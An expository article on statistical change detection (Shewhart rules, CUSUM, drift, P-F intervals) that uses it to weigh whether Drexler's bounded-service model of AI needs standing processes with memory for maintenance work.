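# Slow drift and low-and-slow intrusions: what periodic checks without memory miss

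## Bounded checks, memory and standing processes

Engineers maintain computer systems, machines and buildings largely by inspecting them at intervals. Inspections catch faults that are already large. They work less well against faults that grow slowly and intruders who keep each action small, because the system may be within its limits at each inspection even when comparing the results would reveal a problem. This matters for artificial intelligence because one proposal for organising very capable AI would split all work, including maintenance, into separate tasks that each come to an end.

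Suppose a web server handles a million requests a day and, when healthy, fails to answer 0.2% of them, or 2,000. Every morning a program counts the previous day's failures and raises an alarm if they exceed 1% of requests, or 10,000. Then a small software fault starts to raise the daily count by 50 each day. The server has 2,050 failures on the first day of the fault and exactly 10,000 on day 160, which is still too few to raise the alarm. The count first exceeds the limit on day 161 and triggers the alarm. By then, about 650,000 requests have failed that would have succeeded at the old rate.

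The morning program is a *periodic check*, a bounded task that inspects a system at intervals and returns a verdict. A *bounded task* is work with a set scope, limited time and resources, and a defined end. A check's *threshold* is the value a measurement must pass before the check raises an alarm, here 1%.

A lower threshold of 0.5% would have caught the fault on day 61, but it would also cause *false alarms*, which are alarms when nothing is wrong with the server. A network fault elsewhere or a burst of malformed requests can lift a healthy server's failure rate to 0.6% or 0.8% for a day. If a team looks after 500 servers and each has one such day in a hundred, the team gets an average of five false alarms a day, and people soon stop responding to them. So the team sets the threshold well above the ordinary level, and a slow fault can grow undetected until it reaches that threshold.

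The morning program also keeps nothing from earlier runs. On day 80 it finds a rate of 0.6% and passes the server, and it would do the same whether the rate a week earlier had been 0.2% or 0.9%. A check whose verdict depends only on what it observes in the present run is a *memoryless check*. A *record* is anything kept from earlier checks in a form that later ones can read, from a single number to a full log. The 1% written into the program is not a record, since no result ever changes it. A program that starts anew each morning but uses a file of earlier counts to reach its verdict is not memoryless. How long a program has been running does not affect whether it is memoryless.

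### Work that ends and work that does not

The proposal to divide AI work into bounded tasks comes from K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that highly capable AI could take the form of many services instead of one general agent. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, and services typically "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". In his standard example, a translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, however much intelligence it applies to the task.

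The bounds are there for safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a wide range of final goals would give an intelligent agent reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, since both help achieve almost any goal. Drexler replied that this holds for goals of indefinite scope and duration. A system whose job ends with the sentence would waste effort by trying to outlive it. The glossary of the online forum LessWrong accordingly contrasts an AI service with an agent that carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period. Drexler still had a place for agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk that preceded the report, Drexler (2018) counted self-driving cars and many other services as agents with bounded tasks and goals, because they plan and interact with the world.

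Maintenance is a hard case for this scheme because the work of keeping a server healthy never ends, whereas a translation is finished when the client has the text. Researchers who program software agents make a standard distinction between achievement goals and maintenance goals. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) expresses it in temporal logic, a notation for what holds at which moments in a sequence of states. For a condition φ, the achievement goal is ◇φ, "φ holds eventually", and the maintenance goal is □φ, "φ always holds". A single moment at which φ is true is enough to satisfy the first, but no finite period of good behaviour is enough to establish the second. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls maintenance goals invariant goals, and gives the example of a car that must never collide with anything, whatever else it is doing.

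Still, much of the work inside a maintenance goal does end. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues also describe a reactive kind, in which the agent waits for things to go wrong and then fixes them. They write it □(¬φ → ◇φ), which means that whenever φ fails, it eventually holds again. The inner part of that formula is an ordinary achievement goal. *Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals* (Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith, 2015) gives the example of a Mars rover that must keep its battery at 30% or more. When the charge falls below that level, the rover adopts the goal of stopping to recharge, and drops it once the battery is full enough. Even the maintenance goal itself lapses once the rover has explored the rock and the canyon it came for, because the battery level no longer matters.

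Drexler answers the hard case in a similar way. He writes in his report that monitoring the quality of services, aggregating data across tasks and upgrading the systems that provide services are all bounded in scope and duration. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later restatement of his views, compares the arrangement to a large human project, in which units carry out tasks with defined scopes and budgets, monitoring reveals problems, and planners revise the plan.

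So one can split "always" into days and give each day to a fresh task, but those tasks will miss any problem that shows only across several days. In the server's case φ was "no more than 1% of requests fail", and φ was true on each of the 160 days, so every daily task succeeded. The rover, by contrast, can act before the battery runs low as well as after. In the example of Thangarajah and colleagues, it may choose to drive more slowly because it takes into account one earlier recharge and predicts that it will soon need another.

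### Four properties of a "standing process"

Someone who looks at the server's 160 passes may well conclude that the job needs a standing process that stays with the machine and watches it. The term "standing process" combines four properties: keeping a record, running without interruption, having authority to act, and holding a continuing goal. A system can easily have some of these without the others.

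A ship's logbook keeps a record, but it doesn't run continuously or have authority to act or a lasting purpose. A security camera that feeds a live screen without a recorder runs continuously but keeps no record. Authority to act can also exist with almost none of the others. Kubernetes' *Controllers*, a documentation page for a widely used system that runs software across many machines, describes an object called a Job, which carries out a task and then stops. A Job with permission to restart a server can do so without any history or any purpose beyond the restart.

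A continuing goal with nothing else attached is harder to find, and perhaps there is no such thing. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues define a goal as something the agent has chosen to put effort into bringing about, which distinguishes it from a mere specification of desired behaviour. By that definition, a written rule that the error rate must stay under 1%, left in a drawer for years, is nobody's goal until someone can and does act on it. That someone can be the firm that owns the server rather than a program, so the goal can continue even if every program the firm runs finishes and disappears.

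The thermostat is the most instructive case because it has three of the properties but lacks the record. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) uses its acceptable temperature range as an example of a maintenance goal, which a system keeps pursuing after first achieving it. Kubernetes uses the thermostat to explain control loops, which never terminate. The thermostat compares the actual temperature with the desired one and turns equipment on or off to bring the two closer. Kubernetes controllers do the same for software. They act on the current state, not on transitions between states, according to the GoLinuxCloud tutorial *Desired State vs Actual State in Kubernetes*, so the basic design needs no history.

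A process that runs without interruption can have as little memory as a daily check. If the boiler behind the thermostat loses a little efficiency every week, the thermostat runs it longer and the room stays at 20 degrees. Nothing in the loop adds up the hours of burning, so it could run for ten years without a pause and the decline would still go unnoticed until the first night too cold for the boiler to keep up.

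This section therefore uses two terms more narrowly than ordinary speech does. A *standing process* runs without a set end and keeps its own history, but it need not plan or act. A *standing agent* is a standing process that also chooses and takes actions toward a continuing goal. A program that logs the server's error rate indefinitely is a standing process. If it also decides when to restart the server and which settings to change to keep the rate down, it is a standing agent. Drexler's safety concern applies to the agent, because only the agent has an open-ended goal.

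### The argument in five steps

The reasoning that leads from the server to a standing process can be set out as follows.

1. Some harmful changes stay below any threshold that a single check can afford.
2. The same changes show in many checks taken together.
3. A memoryless check discards the earlier results.
4. So a memoryless check misses harm that a history would reveal.
5. So the work needs a standing process.

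Step 1 depends heavily on the word "afford", because a team can set the threshold as low as it likes if it accepts more false alarms. The server's fault did eventually cross the 1% line, so for that fault step 1 is true only of the damage done before day 161. It is true without qualification of a change that stops below the threshold. Had the failure rate levelled off at 0.9%, the morning program would have kept passing the server indefinitely, despite 7,000 extra failures a day. A software fault would level off below the threshold only by accident, but an intruder who knows the threshold can deliberately stay under it.

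Step 2 is a statistical claim that factory quality control has relied on for decades. One tool, dating from 1959, is the exponentially weighted moving average, a running average that gives recent measurements the most weight. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, a set of course notes, explains that it responds faster to a shift in the mean than a chart of individual measurements does, because it uses all the data collected so far. (The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a running total of deviations, serves the same purpose.) The server example shows roughly why this works. The server's failure rate averages about 0.28% over the first thirty days of the fault and about 0.43% over the next thirty. One unusual day at 0.6 points above normal moves a thirty-day average by only 0.02 points, so a rise of 0.15 points stands out in the averages when it would have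 been lost among the daily figures. The step works only if the change affects what is being measured. If the fault had made the server slow without making requests fail, daily failure counts would not reveal it, however many were collected.

Step 3 is true by definition, but only observation can show whether the checks that people and AI systems carry out are memoryless. Step 4 follows from the first three steps if "a history" means one that somebody kept for long enough and that somebody or something then compares.

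Step 5 does not follow from step 4. The first four steps concern what information a verdict uses and don't address how long any process runs. They support the need for a record, but the need for a standing process requires the further premise that only a process that never stops can keep or use the history.

For the server that premise is false. The morning program can add one line to a file, giving the day's failure rate, and then exit. Once a month a second program can read the last sixty lines, compare the two monthly averages and exit. On day 60 it would detect that the rate had gone up by half, about a hundred days before the old alarm would have sounded. Both programs are bounded tasks, and only the file and a clock to start the next run are needed between them. Drexler presumably had something like this in mind when he put the aggregation of data across tasks on his list of bounded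 work, although he offers the list as a "brief sketch" and asserts the point more than he demonstrates it.

The further premise might still be true of other work. It would be true where the useful part of a history is a familiarity with the system that nobody can write down for a newcomer, or where the harm begins and ends between two checks. It might also be true where no one can tell in advance which measurements will matter, so the file never includes the right ones. The dispute over Drexler's proposal is partly about how common such work is. Even where the premise is true, it supports only a standing process with continuous monitoring and memory. Authority to act and a continuing goal would each need a separate argument.

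## What one check can detect, and what many checks together can

The server's 2,000 failures a day is an average. A healthy day might have 1,700 or 2,400, because traffic varies and failures tend to come in bunches. Engineers call this variation *noise* and measure it by the *standard deviation* (σ), roughly the typical distance between a measurement and the mean. Suppose the server's σ is 500 failures, leaving out its occasional bad days. A fault that adds 250 failures a day then shifts the mean by 0.5σ, so most days with the fault look much like days without it.

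A check that uses only today's count has only one setting to adjust, the alarm threshold. If the noise follows the normal distribution (the bell curve), a threshold of 2,500 failures would raise an alarm on 31% of faulty days but also on 16% of healthy ones. Raising the threshold to 3,500 would cut false alarms to about one healthy day in 741, but the check would then detect only about one faulty day in 161.

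### The Shewhart rule

The *Shewhart rule* raises an alarm when the present measurement alone passes a threshold. The American statistician Walter Shewhart devised it for factories in the 1920s. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), describes it as one of the earliest procedures of its kind and still common in industry because it is simple. The usual version has two thresholds, 3σ above and 3σ below the normal mean.

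Statisticians judge an alarm rule by its *average run length*, the mean number of checks before an alarm. This should be long when nothing is wrong, since it is then the average interval between false alarms, and short after a change, when it is the average delay before detection. If each check has the same chance p of raising an alarm, independently of the others, the average run length is 1/p. Moustakides (2014), in *Multiple Optimality Properties of the Shewhart Test*, derives this by adding up the chances that no alarm has been raised after zero checks, one check, two checks and so on: 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p.

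The figures for the 3σ rule follow from a table of the normal distribution:

- With no shift, a measurement has a 0.00135 chance of passing each threshold. The total is 0.0027, and 1/0.0027 is about 370 checks between false alarms.
- After a rise of 0.5σ, the upper threshold is 2.5σ from the new mean and the lower one 3.5σ. The chances are 0.00621 and 0.00023, which give an average delay of about 155 checks.
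- After a rise of 1σ, the distances are 2σ and 4σ. The chances are 0.02275 and 0.00003, and the delay is about 44 checks.

So the server's extra 250 failures a day would continue for about five months on average. The time to detection would vary widely, since run lengths of this kind have a standard deviation about equal to their mean, according to *Average Run Length (ARL)* by the software company SigmaXL. More than a third of the time, a 0.5σ fault would still be undetected after 155 checks.

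Thresholds at 2σ would shorten the delay to 14 checks, but false alarms would come every 22 checks, so an engineer would have little reason to believe an alarm. Taking more measurements in each check also shortens the delay. Averaging four independent measurements halves the noise, so a 1σ shift in the individual measurements becomes a 2σ shift in their average, and the 3σ rule detects it in about six checks instead of 44. This works for a factory that can pull extra parts off the line, but the server's daily count already includes every request, so the program has nothing more to measure that day.

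### Adding up the evidence

The CUSUM, the running total mentioned in the previous section, also uses measurements from earlier days. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. It adds up the evidence that something has changed and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

The evidence from one measurement is its *log-likelihood ratio*, ℓ. To calculate it, one divides how probable the measurement would be after the change by how probable it would be without the change, and takes the natural logarithm. The result is positive if the measurement fits the change better and negative if it fits the old state better. Write x for the distance of a measurement from the normal mean, in units of σ, and δ for the size of the shift to be detected, in the same units. For normal noise the ratio comes out as

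ℓ = δx − δ²/2 = δ(x − δ/2).

For a shift of 1σ this is just x − 0.5. A measurement 2σ above the mean contributes 1.5, which means that it is about 4.5 times as probable after the shift as before it. The running total after check n is

W(n) = max(0, W(n−1) + ℓ(n)), starting from W(0) = 0.

Resetting the sum to zero whenever it goes negative keeps a long healthy period from building up a large negative total, which a later fault would have to cancel before it could raise an alarm. Textbooks usually divide everything by δ, so each step adds x − k, where k = δ/2, and call the threshold h. The two versions are identical when δ = 1.

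*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, works through fifteen simulated measurements with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The process mean is normal for the first seven measurements and about 1.3σ higher for the other eight. The first twelve steps are shown below, rounded to two decimal places.

| Check | x | ℓ = x − 0.5 | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.96 | −2.46 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
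| 3 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 1.64 | 2.13 |
| 5 | −0.95 | −1.45 | 0.67 |
| 6 | −0.03 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 8 (mean has risen) | 1.95 | 1.45 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 1.39 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 1.36 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 0.64 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 0.93 | 5.91 |

The total passes 5 at the twelfth check, the fifth after the rise. None of the fifteen measurements comes near 3σ, so the Shewhart rule raises no alarm. A lower threshold would not have helped, because the highest measurement, 2.14σ, came at the fourth check, when nothing was wrong. Any single-measurement threshold low enough for one of the last eight measurements to exceed it would already have caused a false alarm at the fourth.

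A program can carry out the twelfth step with the new measurement and the number 4.98, without the eleven earlier measurements. The normal mean, σ, k and h stay fixed from check to check, so they aren't part of the record, just as the 1% in the server's morning program isn't a record. A program that also checks for falls in the mean keeps a second total for downward deviations, so its whole record is two numbers, which a bounded task can keep in a file.

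The moving average from the previous section also needs only one number from the past, and statisticians have tried to improve on it by averaging the averages. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) compared double and triple versions with the plain one at equal false-alarm rates. The plain average sooner detected changes that began after the chart had been running for a while, and the paper concludes that the more elaborate versions are not worth the effort.

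### How much sooner the alarm comes

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* also lists average run lengths for the two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, next to those of the 3σ Shewhart rule. *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a post by the statistical software maker JMP, has matching figures and adds a row for 0.25σ.

| Shift in the mean | Shewhart rule, 3σ | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
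|---|---|---|
| none | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25σ | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38.0 |
| 1σ | 43.9 | 10.4 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Readers can check the CUSUM column by hand with David Siegmund's approximation, which Bourazas (2026) gives in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*. With b = h + 1.166, a one-sided CUSUM has an average run length of about (e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / 2k², and after a shift of δ, k − δ replaces k. This gives 469 for the two-sided rule with no shift, 38.0 for a shift of 0.5σ and 10.3 for a shift of 1σ, all within 1% of the published values.

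The CUSUM detects shifts of 0.5σ and 1σ about four times as fast as the Shewhart rule, and it raises fewer false alarms. At 0.25σ, the Shewhart rule raises an alarm every 281 checks with the fault and every 370 without it, so an alarm is almost no evidence that the fault is present. The Shewhart rule becomes faster than the CUSUM at shifts a little above 2.5σ, so factories often run both.

Many factories add "runs rules" to the Shewhart rule, such as an alarm after several measurements in a row on the same side of the mean. This reduces the CUSUM's advantage, according to SAS's software manual page *Cusum Charts Compared with Shewhart Charts*. But a program needs the previous measurements to apply a runs rule, so this improvement also depends on keeping a record. The extra rules also produce many more false alarms.

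The gain can also be smaller than fourfold. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) compares a moving average with a Shewhart rule in short production runs, where monitoring stops after a limited number of inspections. When variability was moderate to high, the moving average cut the delay in detecting small upward shifts by about 15–40%. For shifts of 10% or more, the two rules performed about equally because both raised an alarm within one or two inspections.

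All these run lengths assume that the noise on one day is independent of the noise on the next, which is often untrue of real systems. In an example from Bourazas, a one-sided CUSUM is designed for 200 checks between false alarms, but the actual interval falls to 38 if each measurement retains half of the previous deviation. The usual remedy is to predict each measurement from the previous ones and run the CUSUM on the prediction errors. The run lengths also assume that the team knows the normal mean and σ, though in practice it must estimate them.

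### The best possible delay

Remembering one number gives a fourfold gain. A fuller history might give a larger one, but a theorem limits what any rule can achieve when the change is sudden and lasting.

In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed scoring a detection rule by its longest mean delay, taken over every possible moment of change and every possible series of measurements before it. A lower score is better, provided that the false-alarm rate, defined as the reciprocal of the average run length with nothing wrong, doesn't exceed an agreed limit α. Lorden proved that the CUSUM's score approaches the best possible as α approaches zero. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion at any given false-alarm rate, though Xie and colleagues note that this requires a slight change to the recursion.

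The alternatives considered in these theorems include every rule based on the measurements so far. By Lorden's criterion, a program that stored every measurement and never stopped running could not do better than one that carries a single number from check to check. The result assumes that the measurements are independent and that their behavior before and after the change is known. It does not apply to changes that grow or to an adversary who adapts to the rule.

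For small α the best achievable delay is approximately

|log α| / D,

where D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average evidence that one measurement provides once the change has happened. The formula has a simple interpretation. After the change the CUSUM total rises by D per check on average, and to keep false alarms down to the rate α the threshold has to be about |log α|. For normal noise, x has mean δ after the change, so the mean of δx − δ²/2 is δ² − δ²/2, and D = δ²/2.

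Because D depends on the square of the shift, halving the shift quadruples the limiting delay. At one false alarm in 465 checks, |log α| is 6.14, and the formula gives about 12 checks for a shift of 1σ, 49 for 0.5σ and 197 for 0.25σ. These values are somewhat too high because the formula is exact only in the limit; the actual delay at 1σ is 10.4 checks. A two-sided CUSUM retuned to 0.5σ, with the same interval between false alarms, takes about 30 checks by Siegmund's approximation. Halving the shift therefore roughly triples the delay at this ordinary false-alarm rate, and the factor approaches four as the team allows fewer false alarms.

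Making false alarms rarer, on the other hand, adds little to the CUSUM's delay. Doubling the interval between them requires raising the threshold by about log 2, or 0.69, which adds only 1.4 checks to the delay for a 1σ shift. Doubling the Shewhart rule's interval from 370 to 740 checks increases its delay for the same shift from 44 to about 73. A team that looks after 500 servers needs false alarms to be very rare on each, and the rarer they must be, the more a rule without memory lags behind the CUSUM.

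These formulas count delay in checks, so the time to detection depends on how often the checks run. In a simulated example by Xie and colleagues, the mean shifts by only 0.1σ, far too little to notice in a plot of the measurements. A CUSUM with a low threshold raises an alarm 60 measurements later, which is two months with daily measurements and one second with 60 measurements a second. More frequent checks help only if each one takes a new measurement with its own noise. Counting the same day's failures twice adds no information.

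### Steady drift

The server's original fault grew gradually, adding 50 failures a day, so detection delays for sudden shifts can't simply be applied to it. Memory has less of an advantage with a drift because the early checks contribute very little evidence, when the drift has almost no effect on any measurement, and later the drift becomes large enough for even a memoryless check to notice.

F. F. Gan calculated average delays for the CUSUM under linear drift in 1992. The manual page for *xDcusum.arl*, a function in the statistical program R, reproduces his results for a one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 8. By Siegmund's approximation, this CUSUM has about 740 checks between false alarms, nearly the same as a Shewhart rule with a single threshold 3σ above the mean. The Shewhart column below is a direct calculation for the Shewhart rule.

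| Drift per check | CUSUM delay (Gan) | Shewhart delay | Size of the shift at the average CUSUM delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 15.0 | about 18 | 1.5σ |
| 0.01σ | 52.0 | about 93 | 0.52σ |
| 0.001σ | 187 | about 320 | 0.19σ |

The CUSUM is faster in each row, but always by less than a factor of two. Aerne, Champ and Rigdon (1991) made a similar comparison in *Evaluation of Control Charts under Linear Trend*. For a drift of about 0.0056σ per check, they found that the Shewhart rule took 137 checks to raise an alarm, according to a manual page at RDocumentation. Three moving averages took 77, 86 and 103 checks, according to R Documentation's *xDewma.arl*. The moving averages had 465 checks between false alarms, and a calculation for the Shewhart rule is consistent with about the same interval.

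Detecting a drift even modestly sooner can prevent a good deal of damage, because the damage grows with the square of the delay. At 0.01σ per check, the accumulated excess after 52 checks is less than a third of the excess after 93. At very slow rates, though, comparing delays means little. Gan's slowest drift, 0.0001σ per check, takes 475 checks to raise an alarm. The mean has moved by only about 0.05σ by then, and a large share of those alarms would have occurred without any drift.

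With a σ of 500, the server's fault drifts by 0.1σ a day. The CUSUM would detect it in about 15 days, and a memoryless rule with its threshold at 3σ, or 3,500 failures, would take about 18. The morning program took 161 days, so most of its delay came from its high threshold, which the team had chosen because of the server's occasional bad days. A threshold of 3,500 would cause a false alarm on every one of those days.

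Keeping a record makes the lower threshold practical. The team can cap counts at 3σ in the CUSUM, so that an isolated bad day adds at most 2.75 to a total that must reach 8, and the ordinary days after it gradually bring the total down. A real fault keeps adding to the total, but a check without memory cannot distinguish it from an isolated bad day.

The theory of growing changes is recent. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, replace the constant D with a *growth function* g(n), the total evidence expected from the first n measurements after the change. The best achievable delay is then, for small α, the n at which g(n) reaches |log α|. A sudden shift has g(n) = nD, which gives the old formula again. For a drift of s standard deviations per check, the measurements contribute s²/2, 4s²/2, 9s²/2 and so on, and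 their sum is about s²n³/6. Setting this equal to |log α| gives

n ≈ (6|log α| / s²)^(1/3).

Halving the rate of drift therefore multiplies the limiting delay by about 1.6, whereas halving a sudden shift multiplies it by 4. In Gan's figures, halving the drift from 0.02σ to 0.01σ raises the delay from 35.2 to 52.0 checks, a factor of about 1.5. Faster growth in the evidence shortens the delay further. When the evidence grows exponentially, as it does early in a wave of infections, the delay is proportional to the logarithm of the logarithm of the interval between false alarms, according to *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (2023). A team can then make false alarms extremely rare with very little extra delay.

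Some changes fade instead of growing, and a record may not be enough to detect them. Liang and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds if the evidence per measurement declines slowly, but fails if it declines as 1/n. The total evidence then grows only as fast as log n, and they call the standard sequential test's performance in that case "extremely poor".

A rule designed for drift also needs a larger record than the ordinary CUSUM. How strongly today's measurement is evidence of a drift depends on when the drift began, so the rule has to consider many possible starting days. Liang and colleagues use a CUSUM that keeps a window of recent measurements and tests each starting point within it. A dissertation at Virginia Tech, *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring*, develops a related rule that doesn't need the rate of drift to be guessed in advance. With each alarm,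 the rule estimates when the drift began and how fast it is going, which would help an engineer find the cause. Gan's one-number CUSUM detects the drift but doesn't estimate its rate.

### When the memoryless rule is the best one

Under Lorden's criterion, each check of delay counts against a rule. Some harms, however, don't grow with delay. If an intruder copies a password file in a single visit, neither an alarm the next day nor one the next month can stop the copying. In such cases it makes sense to maximise the chance of an alarm on the first changed measurement.

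For that aim, the Shewhart rule, which compares the likelihood ratio of the present measurement with a fixed threshold and uses nothing else, is exactly optimal. Tomasz Bojdecki obtained a first version of this result, assuming that the time of the change is random. Moustakides (2014) proved it for the worst case over all times of change and all earlier measurements, with a limit on false alarms. Using only the present measurement makes sense if the measurements are independent, because everything before the first changed measurement comes from the healthy system and contains no evidence that a change is about to happen.

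Even the best rule can perform poorly. If a team accepts one false alarm in 741 checks, its chance of catching a 1σ rise on the first changed measurement is at most 2.3%. Improving that chance requires a measurement in which the change stands out more clearly from the noise, because a record of earlier measurements would not help.

For very large changes the two criteria agree. Moustakides shows that the CUSUM becomes the Shewhart rule when the shift is large enough for the permitted false-alarm rate. With a shift of 6.18σ, a team can have 1,000 checks between false alarms and a mean delay of at most 1.001 checks, without using any history. Bourazas reaches the same conclusion by treating the 3σ Shewhart rule as a CUSUM with k = 3 and h = 0. Since k should be half the shift, this rule is ideal for a shift of 6σ.

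In many cases an alarm is useful for a limited time, which falls between requiring detection at the first measurement after a change and allowing Lorden's open-ended delay. Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, count an alarm as a success if it comes within the first ξ measurements after a change, and as a miss otherwise. With ξ = 1, their optimal rule is the Shewhart rule. With ξ = 2, the optimal rule needs memory, because by the second measurement after the change, the previous one also contains evidence.

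Their rule adds up the evidence for each starting point that would still count as a success. For ξ = 2 the change may have begun today or yesterday. If L(n) is today's likelihood ratio and L(n−1) yesterday's, the total is

L(n) + L(n−1)·L(n) = L(n)·(1 + L(n−1)).

Suppose again that the shift to be detected is 1σ and that today's measurement is 2σ above the mean, so that L(n) is about 4.5. If yesterday's measurement was also 2σ above the mean, the total is about 25, and if it was 1σ below, the total is about 5.5. The Shewhart rule would treat these two cases the same. The optimal threshold also varies with the recent likelihood ratios, since strong evidence today may make it worthwhile to wait for tomorrow's measurement.

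In general, the optimal rule needs the previous ξ − 1 likelihood ratios as well as today's. Any window longer than one measurement therefore requires a record, but its size is fixed in advance and older data can be discarded. Tajer and Heydari prove that the rule exactly maximizes the average chance of success when a change occurs at a random moment and the rule has not yet raised an alarm. For the worst case with ξ of 2 or more, they prove only an upper limit on what any rule could achieve, and they withdraw a stronger claim made in an earlier conference version.

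They also find that the threshold doesn't need to vary if the window grows beyond |log α| / D, because a rule with a constant threshold is then close to the best possible even in the worst case. The same quantity sets the CUSUM's limiting delay. For a shift of 0.5σ and one false alarm in 370 checks, it is about 47 checks.

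## Gradual wear and failure under a fixed limit

The server's daily count of failures restarts from zero each morning, so adding up failures across days requires a stored record. Many physical faults, by contrast, accumulate in the object itself. If a crack in a steel beam grows by 0.1 mm a month, it is 6 mm long after five years, and an inspector who has never seen the beam before can measure all of that growth with one reading. The crack's length is a running total, like the CUSUM, so the inspector needs no record of earlier readings.

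Faults of this kind are a serious problem for step 1 of the argument, which says that some harmful changes stay below any threshold a single check can use without raising too many false alarms. Suppose the beam is safe until the crack reaches 20 mm, and the inspector's gauge has a σ of 0.5 mm. A limit of 10 mm is then 20σ above the reading for a sound beam, so false alarms practically never happen, and the crack must pass the limit long before the beam breaks. A memoryless check is good enough here. Mechanics rely on the same fact when they measure tyre tread and brake pads, as does much of industrial maintenance.

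### The P-F interval

The check still has to happen before the machine fails. Maintenance engineers use the term *P-F interval* for the time from potential failure (P), when an inspection can first find the fault, to functional failure (F), when the machine no longer does its job. P depends on the instrument. Ultrasound can find a crack that is still too small to see, so it gives a longer interval than visual inspection does.

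A threshold is useful only if it lies inside this interval. If the server's customers begin to leave when 1% of requests fail, the morning program's alarm on day 161 leaves the team no time. The CUSUM detects the same fault in about 15 days, which leaves them about 145. Keeping a record can therefore lengthen the interval, as a better instrument would.

Suppose wear in a pump bearing becomes detectable 90 days before the bearing fails, and a technician checks it every 30 days with an 80% chance of noticing the wear each time. Three checks fall within the 90 days. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the wear is 0.2³, or 0.8%, compared with 20% for a single check. Frequent checks can make up for a mediocre detector, even without a record of earlier results. Repair time reduces the benefit. If a new bearing takes 30 days to arrive, the third check comes too late to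 prevent the failure, and the chance of failure rises to 0.2², or 4%.

Real bearings don't all give the same warning. The *delay-time model*, which A. H. Christer and W. M. Waller applied to industrial inspection in 1984, describes each fault by the moment it becomes detectable and the delay h from then until failure. Suppose that faults begin at random moments and that an inspection finds every detectable fault. For inspections T days apart, the wait until the next one is equally likely to have any length from 0 to T. A fault with a delay h shorter than T therefore causes a failure with probability 1 − h/T. Averaging over the distribution of delays, f(h), gives the share of faults that end in failure:

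b(T) = ∫₀ᵀ (1 − h/T) f(h) dh.

If the delays follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the share of faults that end in failure is 1 − (m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m)). With a mean of 90 days and an inspection every 30 days, 15% of faults end in failure even with perfect inspections, because 28% of faults cause a failure within 30 days of becoming detectable. If each inspection has only an 80% chance of finding the fault, the share rises to 21%. That is about 25 times the share in the first calculation, although the average warning is still 90 days. Engineers therefore tend to plan around the shortest warning they expect, and a common rule is to inspect at half that interval.

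The model also shows when more inspections stop paying for themselves. If k faults appear per day on average, a breakdown stops the machine for d_b days and an inspection stops it for d days, the fraction of time lost is

D(T) = (k·T·b(T)·d_b + d) / (T + d).

This example assumes one fault per 100 days, perfect inspections and the same exponential delays. Each breakdown takes three days and each inspection a tenth of a day. The total time lost is 5.5 days a year with weekly inspections, 2.8 days with four-weekly ones, and 4.4 days with inspections every 90 days. The inspections can be memoryless, but estimating k and f(h) requires a record of past faults.

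### Checks that miss the same faults

The 0.8% figure comes from multiplying three 20% chances of a miss, which is correct only if a miss at one check doesn't make a miss at the next more likely. Suppose instead that the technician misses 20% of worn bearings because, on some pumps, the sensor sits on the wrong side of the housing. The second and third checks then miss the same bearings as the first, and 20% of worn bearings fail no matter how often the technician checks them. Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. In the table below, a single check always finds 80% of faults on average, but some faults are invisible to every check.

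| Share of faults invisible to every check | Missed by 1 check | Missed by 3 checks | Missed by 12 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 0.8% | almost none |
| 5% | 20% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 20% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A program that starts afresh each month with the same code and the same sensor is very likely to repeat its misses. Saving its results to a file does not help, because the file fills with normal readings. Adding a different kind of check does help, such as measuring the bearing's temperature as well as its vibration. A record of failures can show that a blind spot exists. If 10% of worn bearings fail after three clean checks, when independent misses would produce only 0.8%, the misses cannot be independent.

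### Estimating the time to failure

Even where a fixed limit works, it can only separate machines above it from machines below it. Suppose the limit for a bearing's vibration is 7 mm per second and two bearings read 5. A month ago, one read 4.9 and the other read 4. At those rates, the first will reach the limit in 20 months and the second in two. A check without memory passes both, but a maintenance team with last month's readings would order a part for the second bearing today.

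A forecast from two readings is rough. If each reading has a σ of 0.3, the estimated rate for the second bearing is 1 mm per second per month, give or take 0.42, so the bearing would reach the limit in 1.4 to 3.4 months. With n readings at equal intervals, the standard error of the rate is σ·√(12/(n³ − n)), so six monthly readings reduce it from 0.42 to 0.07 and narrow the forecast to about 1.9 to 2.2 months. Both forecasts assume steady wear. Wear often accelerates, and a straight line then predicts the failure too late.

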